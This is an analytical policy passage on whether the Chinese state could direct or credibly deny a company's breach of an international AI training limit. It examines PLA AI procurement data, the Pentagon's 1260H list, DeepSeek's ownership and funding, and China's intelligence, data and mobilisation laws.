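These examples make an involuntary breach in China more believable than the official American picture suggests. A company that sends a regulator printouts might also send an inspector incomplete training logs. But the examples date from before or near the start of Beijing's crackdown on technology companies, which began in late 2020. In 2022 regulators fined Didi about 8 billion yuan for breaking data rules. Managers who remember that fine would probably be more careful about defying a limit that the central leadership clearly wanted observed.

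### The CSET study of military AI contracts

The best public evidence of who supplies the PLA with AI comes from a study by McFaul and colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. When the PLA awards a public contract, it often publishes a notice that names the winner. The researchers collected notices from January 2023 to December 2024 and used keyword searches and language models to pick out those related to AI. They also labelled a sample by hand to check the models' accuracy. They found 2,857 AI-related notices, which named 1,560 different organisations as winners.

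They defined "AI-related" broadly to include drones, translation software, virtual-reality training and smart manufacturing as well as AI models. They then credited each subsidiary's contracts to its parent, where the subsidiary named one, and looked more closely at the 338 organisations with at least two contracts. They divided these suppliers into state-owned enterprises, research institutions, and "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that do not report state ownership.

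| Type of supplier | Suppliers with at least two awards | Total value of their contracts | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

The nontraditional vendors made up 72 per cent of these suppliers and won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, but they received only about 26 per cent of the money, compared with 63 per cent for the state-owned enterprises. These spending shares cover only contracts with a published price, roughly three-quarters of the total. CETC alone won 90 contracts, and 11 of the 15 most successful suppliers were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties. Among civilian universities, Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 contracts and Tsinghua University won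 seven, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones.

The study counted a company as a nontraditional vendor if it did not declare state ownership, and McFaul and colleagues think many of these companies almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state. The figure of nearly three-quarters therefore does not show what share of suppliers are independent of the state.

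iFlytek Digital won 20 contracts, the most of any nontraditional vendor. It was a subsidiary of iFlytek until 2021, when the parent reportedly sold its shares, but the people who ultimately benefited from the new ownership were iFlytek executives. The sale changed the legal relationship between the two companies without necessarily changing who ran them. The other example is Sichuan Tengden, which makes military drones. A former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute founded it in 2016, and it soon received large investments from two regional governments. It has since supplied a combat drone to the PLA Rocket Force, one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector selling the Chinese military a complete weapons system. Tengden could call itself private, but its founder, funding and main customer would make it hard for Beijing to claim that it knew nothing of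 the company's work.

PLA buying through these notices grew from 2023 to 2024. The researchers lack some records from early 2023, so the fairest comparison is between the last eight months of each year. The number of notices rose 20 per cent, from 1,039 to 1,249, and their total value rose 12.5 per cent, to 183.2 million dollars.

It is much less clear whether fusion policy caused private companies to take part. Two-thirds of the nontraditional vendors were founded after 2010, and 73 of them from 2015 to 2017, when Xi was promoting fusion hardest. But these were also boom years for Chinese technology companies. McFaul and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the policy is responsible. Their data start in 2023, so they cannot compare private participation before and after Xi's reforms. Any military that wanted AI in 2023 would probably have bought some of it from young companies, with or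 without a fusion policy.

The study also leaves out classified purchases, and the researchers do not claim that it represents PLA buying as a whole. The notices with a published price total $535.5 million over two years, while China's annual military budget is several hundred billion dollars. Most of the contracts are small, and those the researchers describe are for applications such as drone control, data analysis and simulation. An average award to a nontraditional vendor would pay for only a tiny part of a frontier training run.

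A government that used a company as cover would not announce the contract, so these records are unlikely to reveal a directed breach. They do show that the PLA has ordinary commercial relations with hundreds of companies outside the declared state sector. Such a relationship could make a secret arrangement easier to set up, because officers would already know the company's managers and could move the work to unpublished contracts. But most suppliers presumably just sell drones and software, and selling to the PLA does not put a company under its command.

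### The dispute over how far fusion has gone

Some American officials believe that fusion has largely erased the line between Chinese companies and the state. If they are right, foreigners can learn almost nothing from a company's private status. General Joseph Dunford, then the most senior American military officer, warned that Google's work with civilian partners in China could benefit the Chinese military, even directly. The Pentagon took a similar position in a June 2026 press release, which said that fusion helps the PLA acquire technology from organisations that "appear to be civilian entities" (quoted in Baker McKenzie's *US Government Updates 1260H List of Chinese Military Companies*, 2026).

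Kania and Laskai argue that fusion was still mostly an aspiration when they wrote. Chinese experts they cite estimated that only 2 per cent of private high-tech companies did defence work in 2019, mainly in supporting roles, up from less than 1 per cent in 2010. Companies that wanted military business complained about licences, secrecy rules and other red tape, and many could earn more from civilian customers. The state conglomerates had a protected position and little reason to share it. Chinese strategists thought the United States had best combined its civilian and military industries, and they copied some of its methods.

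The CSET study is more recent and gives some support to both sides. Private companies clearly play a real part in the PLA's AI purchases, perhaps a larger one than the 2 per cent estimate might suggest. But the two sets of figures cannot be compared to measure progress, because that estimate was a share of all private high-tech companies, while CSET counted winners of AI contracts. In the CSET data, nontraditional vendors won 61 per cent of the contracts they bid for, and state-owned enterprises won 63 per cent of theirs. This suggests real competition, although the data omit weaker bidders because each notice lists only the three strongest bids. McFaul and colleagues still find high barriers for newcomers, especially in major weapons systems.

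The evidence is consistent with a separation between Chinese companies and the military that has weakened but still exists. Much of the disagreement comes from conflating whether Chinese companies routinely serve the military with whether the state could make a particular company do so. Kania and Laskai have the better case on routine service, at least up to 2020, but they largely agree with their opponents about the state's power over a single company.

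Foreign beliefs about fusion could also affect how Beijing behaves after a breach. If other governments assume that every Chinese company acts for the state, Beijing gains little by admitting that a company deceived it and may prefer to deny that the breach happened. The same assumption makes a private company less useful as cover with Washington, though perhaps not with governments that want to keep trading with China.

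### The Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies"

On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu, the carmaker BYD and many others to its list of "Chinese military companies". The list, known as 1260H after a section of a 2021 defence law, grew from roughly 130 entities to 188, according to the news agency AP. Listing bars the Pentagon from contracting with a company directly and, starting in 2027, from buying its products through others. It is not a formal sanction, but it also tends to deter investors and business partners.

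The legal definition of a "Chinese military company" is broader than the name suggests. Cleary Trade Watch's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026) explains that the law covers companies that the Chinese government or its military bodies own or control, as well as those that contribute to military-civil fusion. The companies must operate in the United States, directly or indirectly. In the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), the Pentagon also relies on "affiliation" with a state body, which can be indirect. A company can count as a fusion contributor if it is affiliated with the industry ministry, has its premises in a fusion zone, or has knowingly received state help connected with military-industrial planning.

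The Pentagon gave the same two reasons for listing Alibaba and Baidu. It said that each company was indirectly affiliated with the assets commission, and that each contributed to military-civil fusion because it was affiliated with the industry ministry. It did not explain what the affiliation consisted of for either company. It made much stronger claims about some other companies on the list. It said that the aircraft maker AVIC is directly owned and controlled by the assets commission, that the shipping group COSCO officially acts on behalf of the PLA, and that the drone maker JOUAV is directly affiliated with the PLA. JOUAV won 12 AI-related contracts in the CSET data, which gives some independent support to the claim about its affiliation.

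Several companies qualified partly because the government had named them "Little Giants", a title for innovative small and medium-sized businesses. The title can bring state support, but more than 10,000 companies hold it, so it would be a poor guide to which companies take orders from the military.

The history of the list also raises doubts about how the Pentagon compiled it. On 13 February it posted a version that already included Alibaba and Baidu, then withdrew it the same day without explanation. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, found that the June list was almost identical but kept two memory-chip makers, YMTC and CXMT, that the February version had dropped. Ynetnews noted that the withdrawal came while officials were preparing for President Trump's visit to Beijing, and that politicians hostile to China had criticised the removal of the chipmakers. Diplomacy or political pressure could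 have influenced the list, but these facts don't prove that either decided who was on it.

Baidu called the suggestion that it was a military company "entirely baseless". Alibaba said that it had no part in any fusion strategy, and sued the US Defense Department. According to AP's *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (2026), the company told the court that it has an independent board, holds no military licence and has no relationship with the assets commission. It said that it must comply with the industry ministry's rules, as American companies in China must, but that "a regulator is not an affiliate". Hindustan Times' *Alibaba sues the US, seeking removal from Pentagon's blacklist* reported the company's complaint that it had answered the Pentagon's questions and submitted evidence for months without getting a reply.

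Company denials, like a government's, prove little by themselves, but Alibaba's point about regulators is fair. If answering to a ministry makes a company an affiliate of the state, nearly every large company in China qualifies, and the test cannot distinguish those the state controls. In October a judge stopped the US government from penalising defence contractors that share lobbyists with Alibaba, but the judge did not rule on the blacklisting itself, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba wins ruling on lobbying ban tied to US blacklisting*.

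Courts have examined the evidence more closely in other cases. The Pentagon had listed WuXi AppTec, a company that makes and tests drugs for others, partly because a fund belonging to AVIC appeared to hold a 5.32 per cent stake in it. According to National Law Review's *BIOSECURE Act Update* (2026), the court found that 5.32 per cent was the share of the fund's own money invested in WuXi AppTec, and that the fund owned only about 0.001 per cent of the company. The judge blocked the listing in August, and the Pentagon removed the company from its list in November. The ruling was preliminary, however, and EconoTimes' *Reuters Says Pentagon Removed WuXi AppTec After Court Injunction* (2026) notes that the Pentagon may list the company again if it explains its evidence accurately.

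A place on the Pentagon's 1260H list therefore proves little about state control. AVIC's listing records undisputed state ownership. In its published reasons for listing Alibaba and Baidu, the Pentagon did not claim that the state appoints managers, approves research or can order a training run, and the law did not require it to show any of this. Absence from the list does not clear a company either. In June the Pentagon removed ten entities because they did not operate in the United States, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). A laboratory that did no business in the United States could work entirely for the PLA and stay off the list.

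The Pentagon may also have evidence that it has not published. A week after the WuXi AppTec ruling, an appeals court considered the case of DJI, the world's largest drone maker. CNA's *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist* reported that the judges found "no publicly stated rationale" for the Pentagon's belief that DJI contributes to China's defence industry. They left DJI on the list and sent the case back to a lower court, which may examine the classified record. An American judge can read such a record in private, but if Washington accused Beijing of directing a breach of an AI limit, other governments would have to decide how far to trust secret evidence that Washington might be unwilling to show them.

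## DeepSeek: who owns and steers a private Chinese AI developer

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou in eastern China, is probably the Chinese AI developer best known abroad. It took no money from outside investors for its first three years, then raised more than 150 billion yuan (about 23 billion dollars) in two rounds in 2026, partly from the Chinese state. If DeepSeek broke an AI limit, Beijing could point to the company's private founder and foreign governments could point to its state investors, but neither fact would show who had decided on the breach.

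### A hedge fund's AI laboratory

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, made his money in quantitative trading, in which computer models choose investments. His hedge fund, High-Flyer, built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia chips before the United States restricted exports of such chips in 2022. Liang started DeepSeek in 2023 and funded it mainly from High-Flyer's resources. DeepSeek became famous in early 2025 because its V3 and R1 models came close to the best American systems at a much lower reported cost.

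Liang had always said he would not accept outside funding or dilute his ownership. He changed course in 2026 to pay for computing power and better staff benefits, according to *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*, a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. In April, shortly before the first funding round, he raised his direct stake in DeepSeek's main operating company from 1 to 34 per cent. A partnership, Ningbo Cheng'en, held the other 66 per cent. *DeepSeek增資 創辦人梁文鋒持股從1％飆至34％*, from the US Chinese-language newspaper 世界新聞網, put his total economic interest at 84.29 per cent and his voting share at 100 per cent. The two figures can differ because the manager of a partnership can control its votes without owning all of its capital.

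### The two funding rounds of 2026

In June DeepSeek raised about 51 billion yuan. Liang put in about 20 billion, the internet company Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. The National AI Industry Investment Fund, which the government set up in early 2025, invested 1 billion. The fund had once planned a much larger role and at one point planned to lead the round, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*.

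DeepSeek never announced the round, and most of these sums come from unnamed people who knew about the deal, but company filings allow a partial check. The listed luggage maker Anhui Korrun had to disclose that a fund it backed had paid 2.9 billion yuan for an indirect 0.8265 per cent of DeepSeek, which values the whole company at about 351 billion yuan. Registry records in 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) show the national AI fund holding about 0.28 per cent, which would have cost close to 1 billion yuan at the same price. The other outside investors held 8.52 per cent through a joint investment vehicle. That stake would have cost about 30 billion yuan, which also fits the press reports. There is no similar check on Liang's 20 billion yuan.

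The second round, in the autumn, was twice as large, at about 105.5 billion yuan. State-linked investors supplied 27 per cent of the money, up from 2 per cent in the first round, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, as relayed by the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi. The 2 per cent was the national fund's 1 billion yuan. The fund put in another billion in the second round, and several much larger state-linked institutions joined it, including China Mobile, China Telecom, China Life and the investment bank CITIC Securities.

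Registry records support the claim that the state's share rose sharply. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) lists China Mobile and a CITIC Securities entity as the third- and fourth-largest contributors to the new investment vehicle, with about 7.7 per cent each, or roughly 8 billion yuan. The figure of 27 per cent is harder to confirm because it depends on which investors count as state-linked. Over both rounds, the state's share is about 19 per cent, or nearly 22 per cent excluding Liang's own money.

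DeepSeek's valuation is also uncertain. Yicai puts it at about 615.5 billion yuan after the second round, while 世界新聞網's *中國AI行業最大單輪融資 促DeepSeek梁文鋒身價飆550億美元* puts it at 607.8 billion and notes that the company has not confirmed the figure.

### Capital, votes and decisions

State-linked investors supplied 19 per cent of the new money but together hold only about 5 per cent of DeepSeek, because the company was already worth hundreds of billions of yuan when they bought in. Nearly all of that stake carries no votes.

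Liang achieved this with limited partnerships, in which limited partners supply money and share the profits while a general partner runs the business. Most of DeepSeek's outside investors are limited partners in one of two partnerships that own shares in DeepSeek. The managing partner of the second-round vehicle, Hangzhou Chengyan, is a small consulting company in which Liang owns 99 per cent, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权*. That company votes the partnership's entire 17.3 per cent stake in DeepSeek, and Tencent and China Mobile have no say in the vote.

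First-round investors also agreed not to sell their shares for five years unless DeepSeek went public sooner. In return they got financial information and the first chance to invest in later rounds, according to HK01's *美媒：DeepSeek完成首輪逾¥500億融資 特殊架構保梁文鋒控權*. The exception was the national AI fund, which bought its shares directly, can vote them and did not have to accept the five-year lock-up.

| Investor | Money in both rounds | Approximate stake | Votes in DeepSeek |
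|---|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 billion yuan | 67% | Over 99%, including the partnerships' votes |
| Tencent | 20 billion yuan | 4% | None reported |
| CATL and its chairman | 15 billion yuan | 2.8% | None reported |
| China Mobile | 8 billion yuan | 1.3% | None reported |
| National AI fund | 2 billion yuan | 0.4% | 0.4% |

IT之家 reports the estimate of Liang's stake. The other stakes and China Mobile's contribution are calculated from the registry figures and the reported sums. The calculations assume that the national fund again bought its shares directly and that Liang still controls the votes of Ningbo Cheng'en.

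Under Chinese company law, major changes such as a merger or a new charter need two-thirds of the votes in a company of DeepSeek's type. The national fund holds 0.4 per cent, too little to block anything. But the law also lets a direct shareholder read the minutes of shareholders' meetings, board resolutions and financial reports, and ask to inspect the accounts. The fund may therefore have access to information that investors with far larger indirect stakes do not. It might notice heavy spending on chips, though accounts would not normally show how many computing operations went into one model.

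Shareholders can vote to replace directors or approve new capital, but managers and engineers decide from week to week what to train, on which chips and for how long. Liang runs DeepSeek and controls its votes, so he probably has the last word on both kinds of decision. Someone else could still influence him by offering something he needs or threatening to take it away.

### Milhaupt and Zheng on ownership and control

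The legal scholars Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng argued in *Beyond Ownership* (2015) that ownership is a poor guide to state control in China. In their view, managers of state-owned companies have their own interests and political connections, so the state often has less control over these companies than its shares suggest. They also argued that the state often has more control over private companies than one would expect from ownership alone, because officials hand out subsidies, licences and market access, and can pressure a company outside any formal legal process.

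Large state-owned and private Chinese companies are more alike than their legal status suggests. Both depend on closeness to political power, receive state support and carry out government policy. Milhaupt and Zheng found that in 95 of the 100 largest private companies, the founder or controlling owner was or had been a member of a party or state body, such as a legislature or advisory council.

Those ties are weaker evidence of obedience than they might seem. An entrepreneur may join a provincial legislature to get favours from officials, and Milhaupt and Zheng stress that companies capture parts of the state as well as serving it. They also studied large, established companies, which had time to build such connections, whereas DeepSeek is young and for most of its history did not need the state's money. But in early 2025 Liang attended a symposium held by Premier Li Qiang and, a few weeks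 later, Xi Jinping's meeting with private entrepreneurs.

Their most useful point for an AI limit is that shareholding can mislead about state control in either direction. A treaty that held a government responsible only for companies it majority-owned would miss DeepSeek. But if any state investor counted as proof of control, the treaty would cover nearly every large Chinese technology company, including some that the state barely supervises.

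### The state's other levers

A golden share is a small state shareholding with special rights. In April 2021 a company owned by three state bodies, one of them a fund under China's internet regulator, bought 1 per cent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The state-owned company gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors and chose a government official. In January 2023 the Financial Times reported that a fund under the same regulator had bought 1 per cent of Guangzhou Lujiao, an Alibaba media subsidiary.

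Both subsidiaries work in online media, and the most likely purpose of these stakes is to control what the public can read and watch. A state director on such a board could also read company papers and object to plans, which would make it harder for Beijing to deny knowing about matters that reached the board. But a video subsidiary's board might never discuss the parent company's AI training.

The national AI fund has no reported special right at DeepSeek, such as a veto or a board seat, which a golden share requires. Its stake is still a little like a golden share, because it is tiny and the fund has privileges that other investors lack. 金融界's *中国AI行业最大单轮融资* (2026) relayed The Information's report that first-round investors were not expected to get board seats. The exceptions it listed for the fund were its votes and its freedom to sell.

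The Communist Party can also work inside a company through its members. Party rules require any organisation with at least three full Party members to form a Party cell, and company law obliges firms to provide the conditions for its activities. At the end of 2017, 73 per cent of private companies had a Party organisation, by the Party's own count. The Party committee discusses major decisions before the board does in state-owned companies, but its formal powers are weaker in private ones, where many cells may do little beyond holding meetings and study sessions. Still, a Party secretary who is also a senior manager could pass an instruction to a company without any shareholder knowing.

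Government investment funds are so common in China that their presence in a company reveals little. *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) reports that state-affiliated investors supplied more than 90 per cent of the committed capital one data provider tracked in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79 per cent in 2021. By that standard, DeepSeek has taken rather little state money. Many government funds belong to local governments that mainly want jobs and tax revenue. A fund can still influence a company that will need more money later, but DeepSeek is in a stronger position than most because investors wanted more shares than it offered.

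In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports. The reasons may have been ordinary, such as fear of losing trade secrets or of arrests abroad. But such restrictions would also make a secret breach easier to hide. Defectors have exposed many concealed programmes, and an engineer without a passport would find it much harder to speak to a foreign government.

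Licences give officials influence over products. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could shape public opinion. In November 2026, DeepSeek added two categories of telecommunications business to its registered activities, both of which require a state permit, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 关联公司新增增值电信业务*. Withholding such permits can do a company great commercial harm. But the 2023 rules exempt research that a company does not offer to the public, so officials could follow them properly, never hear about an internal training run, and truthfully deny knowing about it.

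Chips probably give Beijing its strongest influence over DeepSeek, because an AI developer can do very little without them. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the authorities had encouraged the company to use Huawei chips for a new model. DeepSeek ran into technical problems and went back to Nvidia chips for training. Officials had evidently influenced what its engineers attempted, but could not make the hardware work. In January 2026, Reuters reported that Beijing had given DeepSeek conditional approval to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. By April 2026, DeepSeek had a new model, V4, running on Huawei chips, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*.

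DeepSeek has been preparing to list on the stock market in Shanghai, which may give the state another way to influence the company, because it would need approval from the exchange and the securities regulator. A listing would also force DeepSeek to publish far more about its ownership, spending and main customers than it does now, which would help foreign observers.

### US allegations of military support

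The most serious public accusation came in June 2025, when a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. The official said that procurement records of the PLA and related organisations mentioned DeepSeek more than 150 times, and that the company had provided technology services to PLA research institutions. The official also accused it of using shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade American chip controls.

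Reuters could not independently verify the procurement figures, and DeepSeek did not answer its questions. In response to the accusation about chips, Nvidia said its review indicated that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800 chips, a weaker version made for the Chinese market, and not the restricted H100.

The count of 150 mentions is hard to interpret because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, so anyone can download and run the models without asking the company. A PLA hospital may name DeepSeek in a tender because it wants a server able to run the model, and a contractor may name it when selling its own software built on the model. Neither needs to deal with DeepSeek. In 2025, the state-owned arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's technology. This showed that the arms industry found the model useful, but not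 that Liang's staff had worked on the vehicle.

The claim about services to research institutions would be stronger evidence, because someone at DeepSeek would have to provide them. The official did not publish contracts, payments or names that would let outsiders check the claim. Classified files might contain such records, but even those might show only ordinary sales to a military customer, which American developers also make.

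In January 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House of Representatives' committee on China, also alleged that Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek train its models more efficiently and that the Chinese military later used those models. By his account, there was no public sign of military use when Nvidia gave the help, so Nvidia treated DeepSeek as a normal commercial partner. A company could apparently work closely with DeepSeek on training its models without learning who would use them.

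News reports in June 2026 said that the US government had held back from blacklisting DeepSeek. That month, the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies. The decision on DeepSeek is poor evidence of its innocence, because officials may have doubted that their case would hold up in court or wanted to protect trade talks with Beijing.

### How much freedom DeepSeek has had

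There is a good case that Chinese AI start-ups have had unusual freedom. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Angela Zhang argues that Beijing's AI rules are more lenient than they look, because the government wants the industry to grow and enforces them lightly. DeepSeek's early years fit that account. It had no state investor that could demand results, and it set its own research goal, which Liang says is to build artificial general intelligence, a system that matches human abilities. According to a source quoted by Jiang in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026), Liang told investors in 2026 that DeepSeek wanted to do anything that would improve its models' intelligence, and nothing else.

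The terms of the funding rounds are better evidence than Liang's statements, because investors paid to accept them. Some state investors stayed out because they would not join the partnership structure, according to 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*, which relays the Chinese outlet Guancha. Others accepted it with limited information and almost no room to negotiate. It would be odd for state-owned companies to pay billions of yuan for non-voting shares on terms its founder dictated if officials already ran DeepSeek.

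But the state may not have needed to bargain for votes. Beijing might have been content to leave a successful founder in charge while keeping its power over chips, permits and travel. Much of the evidence for DeepSeek's freedom predates R1, when few officials had reason to watch a hedge fund's research project. DeepSeek has since become a symbol of national success, and reports of travel limits and pressure over chips followed soon after. Most likely, DeepSeek has had wide freedom in research that the government could quickly narrow.

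A developer with that much freedom could commit an involuntary breach. Liang controls the votes, few outsiders can see the company's work, and he has promised his investors more intelligent models above all else. He also has the money. Zhidongxi reports that a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips cost about 19 million yuan in China by the end of the second round. At that price the whole round would buy about 5,500 servers, or roughly 44,000 chips. Even at the cautious rate of 10^15 operations a second per chip, these could reach the hypothetical cap of 10^27 operations in about nine months. (DeepSeek has other costs and will not spend everything on one kind of server, but the newest chips are also faster than that.)

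The same figures would make a directed breach harder to trace. Investigators often look for unexplained payments, but a government would not need to send DeepSeek secret money for a training run the company could already afford. An official could speak to Liang in person, promise him more chips and leave no contract. Because so few shareholders have votes or detailed information, they might not have to convince or deceive any other owners. They would still need engineers to run the training, but those engineers might not know whether the idea had come from Liang or from Beijing.

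Public records show that the Chinese state has a growing financial interest in DeepSeek, a very small voting stake in the company, and several ways to put pressure on its founder. They contain no evidence that officials have chosen a model for it to train or told it to break a rule. The records would probably not contain such evidence even if officials had done so, because company registers list shareholders and capital, and a private instruction to Liang would change neither.

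## China's security laws: what a firm can be ordered to do and keep secret

Chinese statutes give security agencies formal powers to demand help from companies and to make them keep that help secret, though an official who wanted DeepSeek to break an AI limit might only need to ask its founder privately. If Beijing blamed a company for breaking a limit, foreign governments would want to know whether officials could have used these formal powers to order the breach, and whether they could have used them to prevent it.

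### The National Intelligence Law

China's legislature passed the National Intelligence Law in June 2017 and made minor changes to it in April 2018. A translation that JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, updated in March 2026 shows no later amendment.

Under Article 7, every organisation and citizen must support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and must keep secret whatever they learn about it. The article does not specify an agency, procedure or kind of help. The power to demand help comes from Article 14, which lets agencies doing intelligence work require organisations and citizens to give "necessary support, assistance or cooperation", in the English version by Du and Yu (2020). Article 5 limits this power to state security bodies such as the MSS, police intelligence units and military intelligence, so the industry ministry or a PLA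 office that buys drones cannot use it.

Less well-known articles might be more useful to an agency that wanted to work through an AI company. Article 12 lets an agency form a cooperative relationship with an organisation and commission work from it. Under Article 16, officers with approval and identification can enter restricted premises, question people and take files. Article 17 lets them requisition buildings and communications equipment and install their own equipment, though they must return the property afterwards and pay for its use. An agency could plausibly rely on these articles to put its own staff inside a data centre.

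Article 8 requires intelligence work to follow the law, respect human rights and protect the lawful interests of individuals and organisations. Anyone who obstructs lawful intelligence work, or leaks state secrets connected with it, risks a warning, up to 15 days in detention, or prosecution if the act is a crime. It is unclear whether declining to help counts as obstruction. Under Article 27, a company that thinks an agency has abused its powers can complain to "the relevant authorities", which must investigate and report back, but the article does not mention a court.

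### Counter-espionage, data and secrecy

The Counter-Espionage Law, which the legislature revised in April 2023, gives state security officers further access to companies. According to the legislature's English text, *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2023), officers on a counter-espionage assignment can inspect a company's electronic equipment and obtain its documents and data. They need approval from the head of a state security office at city level or above. In an espionage investigation, the people and companies concerned must provide information truthfully and "may not refuse".

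Officers may use what they obtain only for counter-espionage, and their requests must stay within the scope of the assignment. Under this law, they could read a laboratory's training logs while looking for a foreign spy, but they could not order the laboratory to train a model.

The same law does more to restrict what employees can tell foreigners. Its definition of espionage includes illegally providing an overseas institution with data "related to national security or interests", even if the data are not state secrets. An engineer who secretly passed training logs to foreign inspectors could easily meet that definition. The MSS can also stop a citizen from leaving China if it decides he might harm national security once abroad. This would give it a legal basis for travel restrictions like those reported at DeepSeek.

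The Data Security Law of 2021 applies to "any information record in electronic or other form", as translated by Stanford University's DigiChina project (*Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2021). That would include training logs and chip inventories. NPC Observer's page on the law (*Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China*) showed no amendments as of February 2026.

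Article 35 of the National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) lets the police and state security agencies demand data for national security purposes or criminal investigations after completing "strict approval formalities". The maximum fine for a company that refuses is 500,000 yuan. A developer that can raise billions of yuan would worry much more about what else officials could do to it.

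Article 36 of China's Data Security Law bars anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without official approval. In serious cases, a company can be fined up to 5 million yuan and lose its business licence. The article also requires Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests according to the treaties China has joined. An AI treaty could therefore give inspectors a lawful way to obtain the data, but they would normally have to go through the Chinese government. It is also debatable whether an international inspectorate would count as a law enforcement body.

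Companies may also find it hard to tell which of their records are secret. Ross's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) reports that the legislature kept the law's broad definition of a state secret when it revised the law in February 2024. The Swedish National China Centre's *Kinas underrättelselag* (2025) describes a further category, "work secrets", which covers less sensitive information whose release could still do harm. Even commercial data may count as a state secret, according to *China's National Security Laws*, a guide from the American research organisation CNA. An employee who is unsure whether a log is secret therefore has a strong reason not to show it to anyone.

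Two State Council decrees from 2026 add to the risk. According to Morgan Lewis' *China's Counter-Sanctions Framework Raises More Questions for Multinational Companies* (2026), Decree 834 restricts some supply-chain investigations, and Decree 835 targets people who carry out or promote certain foreign measures. Paul Hastings' *China Expands Legal Toolkit to Counter Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* warns that doing what a foreign law requires may now create legal risk in China. A foreign auditor who tried to trace a laboratory's chips without Beijing's consent could violate these decrees.

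### The rules on software vulnerabilities

The most precise of these duties concerns software flaws that hackers could exploit. Since September 2021, companies that make software or network equipment have had to report such flaws to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them. Until a flaw is public, nobody may share it with foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC, 2023) has warned that Chinese authorities could exploit flaws before they become public.

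In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a very serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry heard about the flaw from other organisations about two weeks later. It punished Alibaba's cloud business by suspending an information-sharing partnership with it for six months. Alibaba did not make Log4j, so it is debatable whether the two-day deadline applied to it.

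This case is evidence of both the state's power over companies and the limits of that power. The ministry could punish one of China's largest companies even though it had not clearly broken the rules, and the company had little choice but to accept. But Alibaba's staff had told foreigners about an important security flaw before telling their own government, and the ministry did not know about it for two weeks. If Beijing had denied knowing about the flaw then, the denial would probably have been true.

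### The 2026 revision of the mobilisation law

China's legislature adopted a revised National Defence Mobilisation Law on 28 August 2026, which replaced the 2010 law when it took effect on 1 October. China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026) says the revision clarifies which military and civilian authorities are responsible for mobilisation.

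Under the 2010 law, the legislature's standing committee could order mobilisation in response to a threat to China's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity or security. The revised law adds "development interests" to that list, according to Lin's *China defense mobilization law signals preparations for full-scale conflict*. A foreign chip embargo might count as a threat to development interests. But under the constitution, the standing committee, which has more than 150 members, still decides whether to mobilise.

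Peacetime duties would be easier to use quietly. Article 9 of the April 2026 draft required organisations to complete mobilisation preparations in peacetime, as the 2010 law already did. Article 10 required everyone involved to protect any state, work or trade secrets they learned. In principle, officials could ask a developer to keep a large computing cluster ready for military research and treat the request as secret. Inspectors who later found the cluster would have difficulty learning why it existed, although keeping it ready is not the same as training a banned model on it.

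Specialists disagree about how much the revision changes for AI companies. Hoffman, in *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization*, argues that the draft treats models such as Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as assets the state can mobilise. She points out that its duties to stockpile and supply goods now also cover data and software. Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026) finds that Article 8 of the final law brings AI into the mobilisation system. But its list of sectors that owe defence service under Article 60 includes telecommunications and cybersecurity without naming AI.

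Datenna, which sells information about Chinese companies, also claims that Article 7 of the final law lets the state collect any data closely related to mobilisation from any Chinese entity. In the April draft, the article was a single sentence that committed the state to setting up a data system for mobilisation and imposed no duty on companies. Unless the legislature greatly strengthened the wording before August, Datenna's claim is much broader than the text supports.

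### The dispute over Huawei

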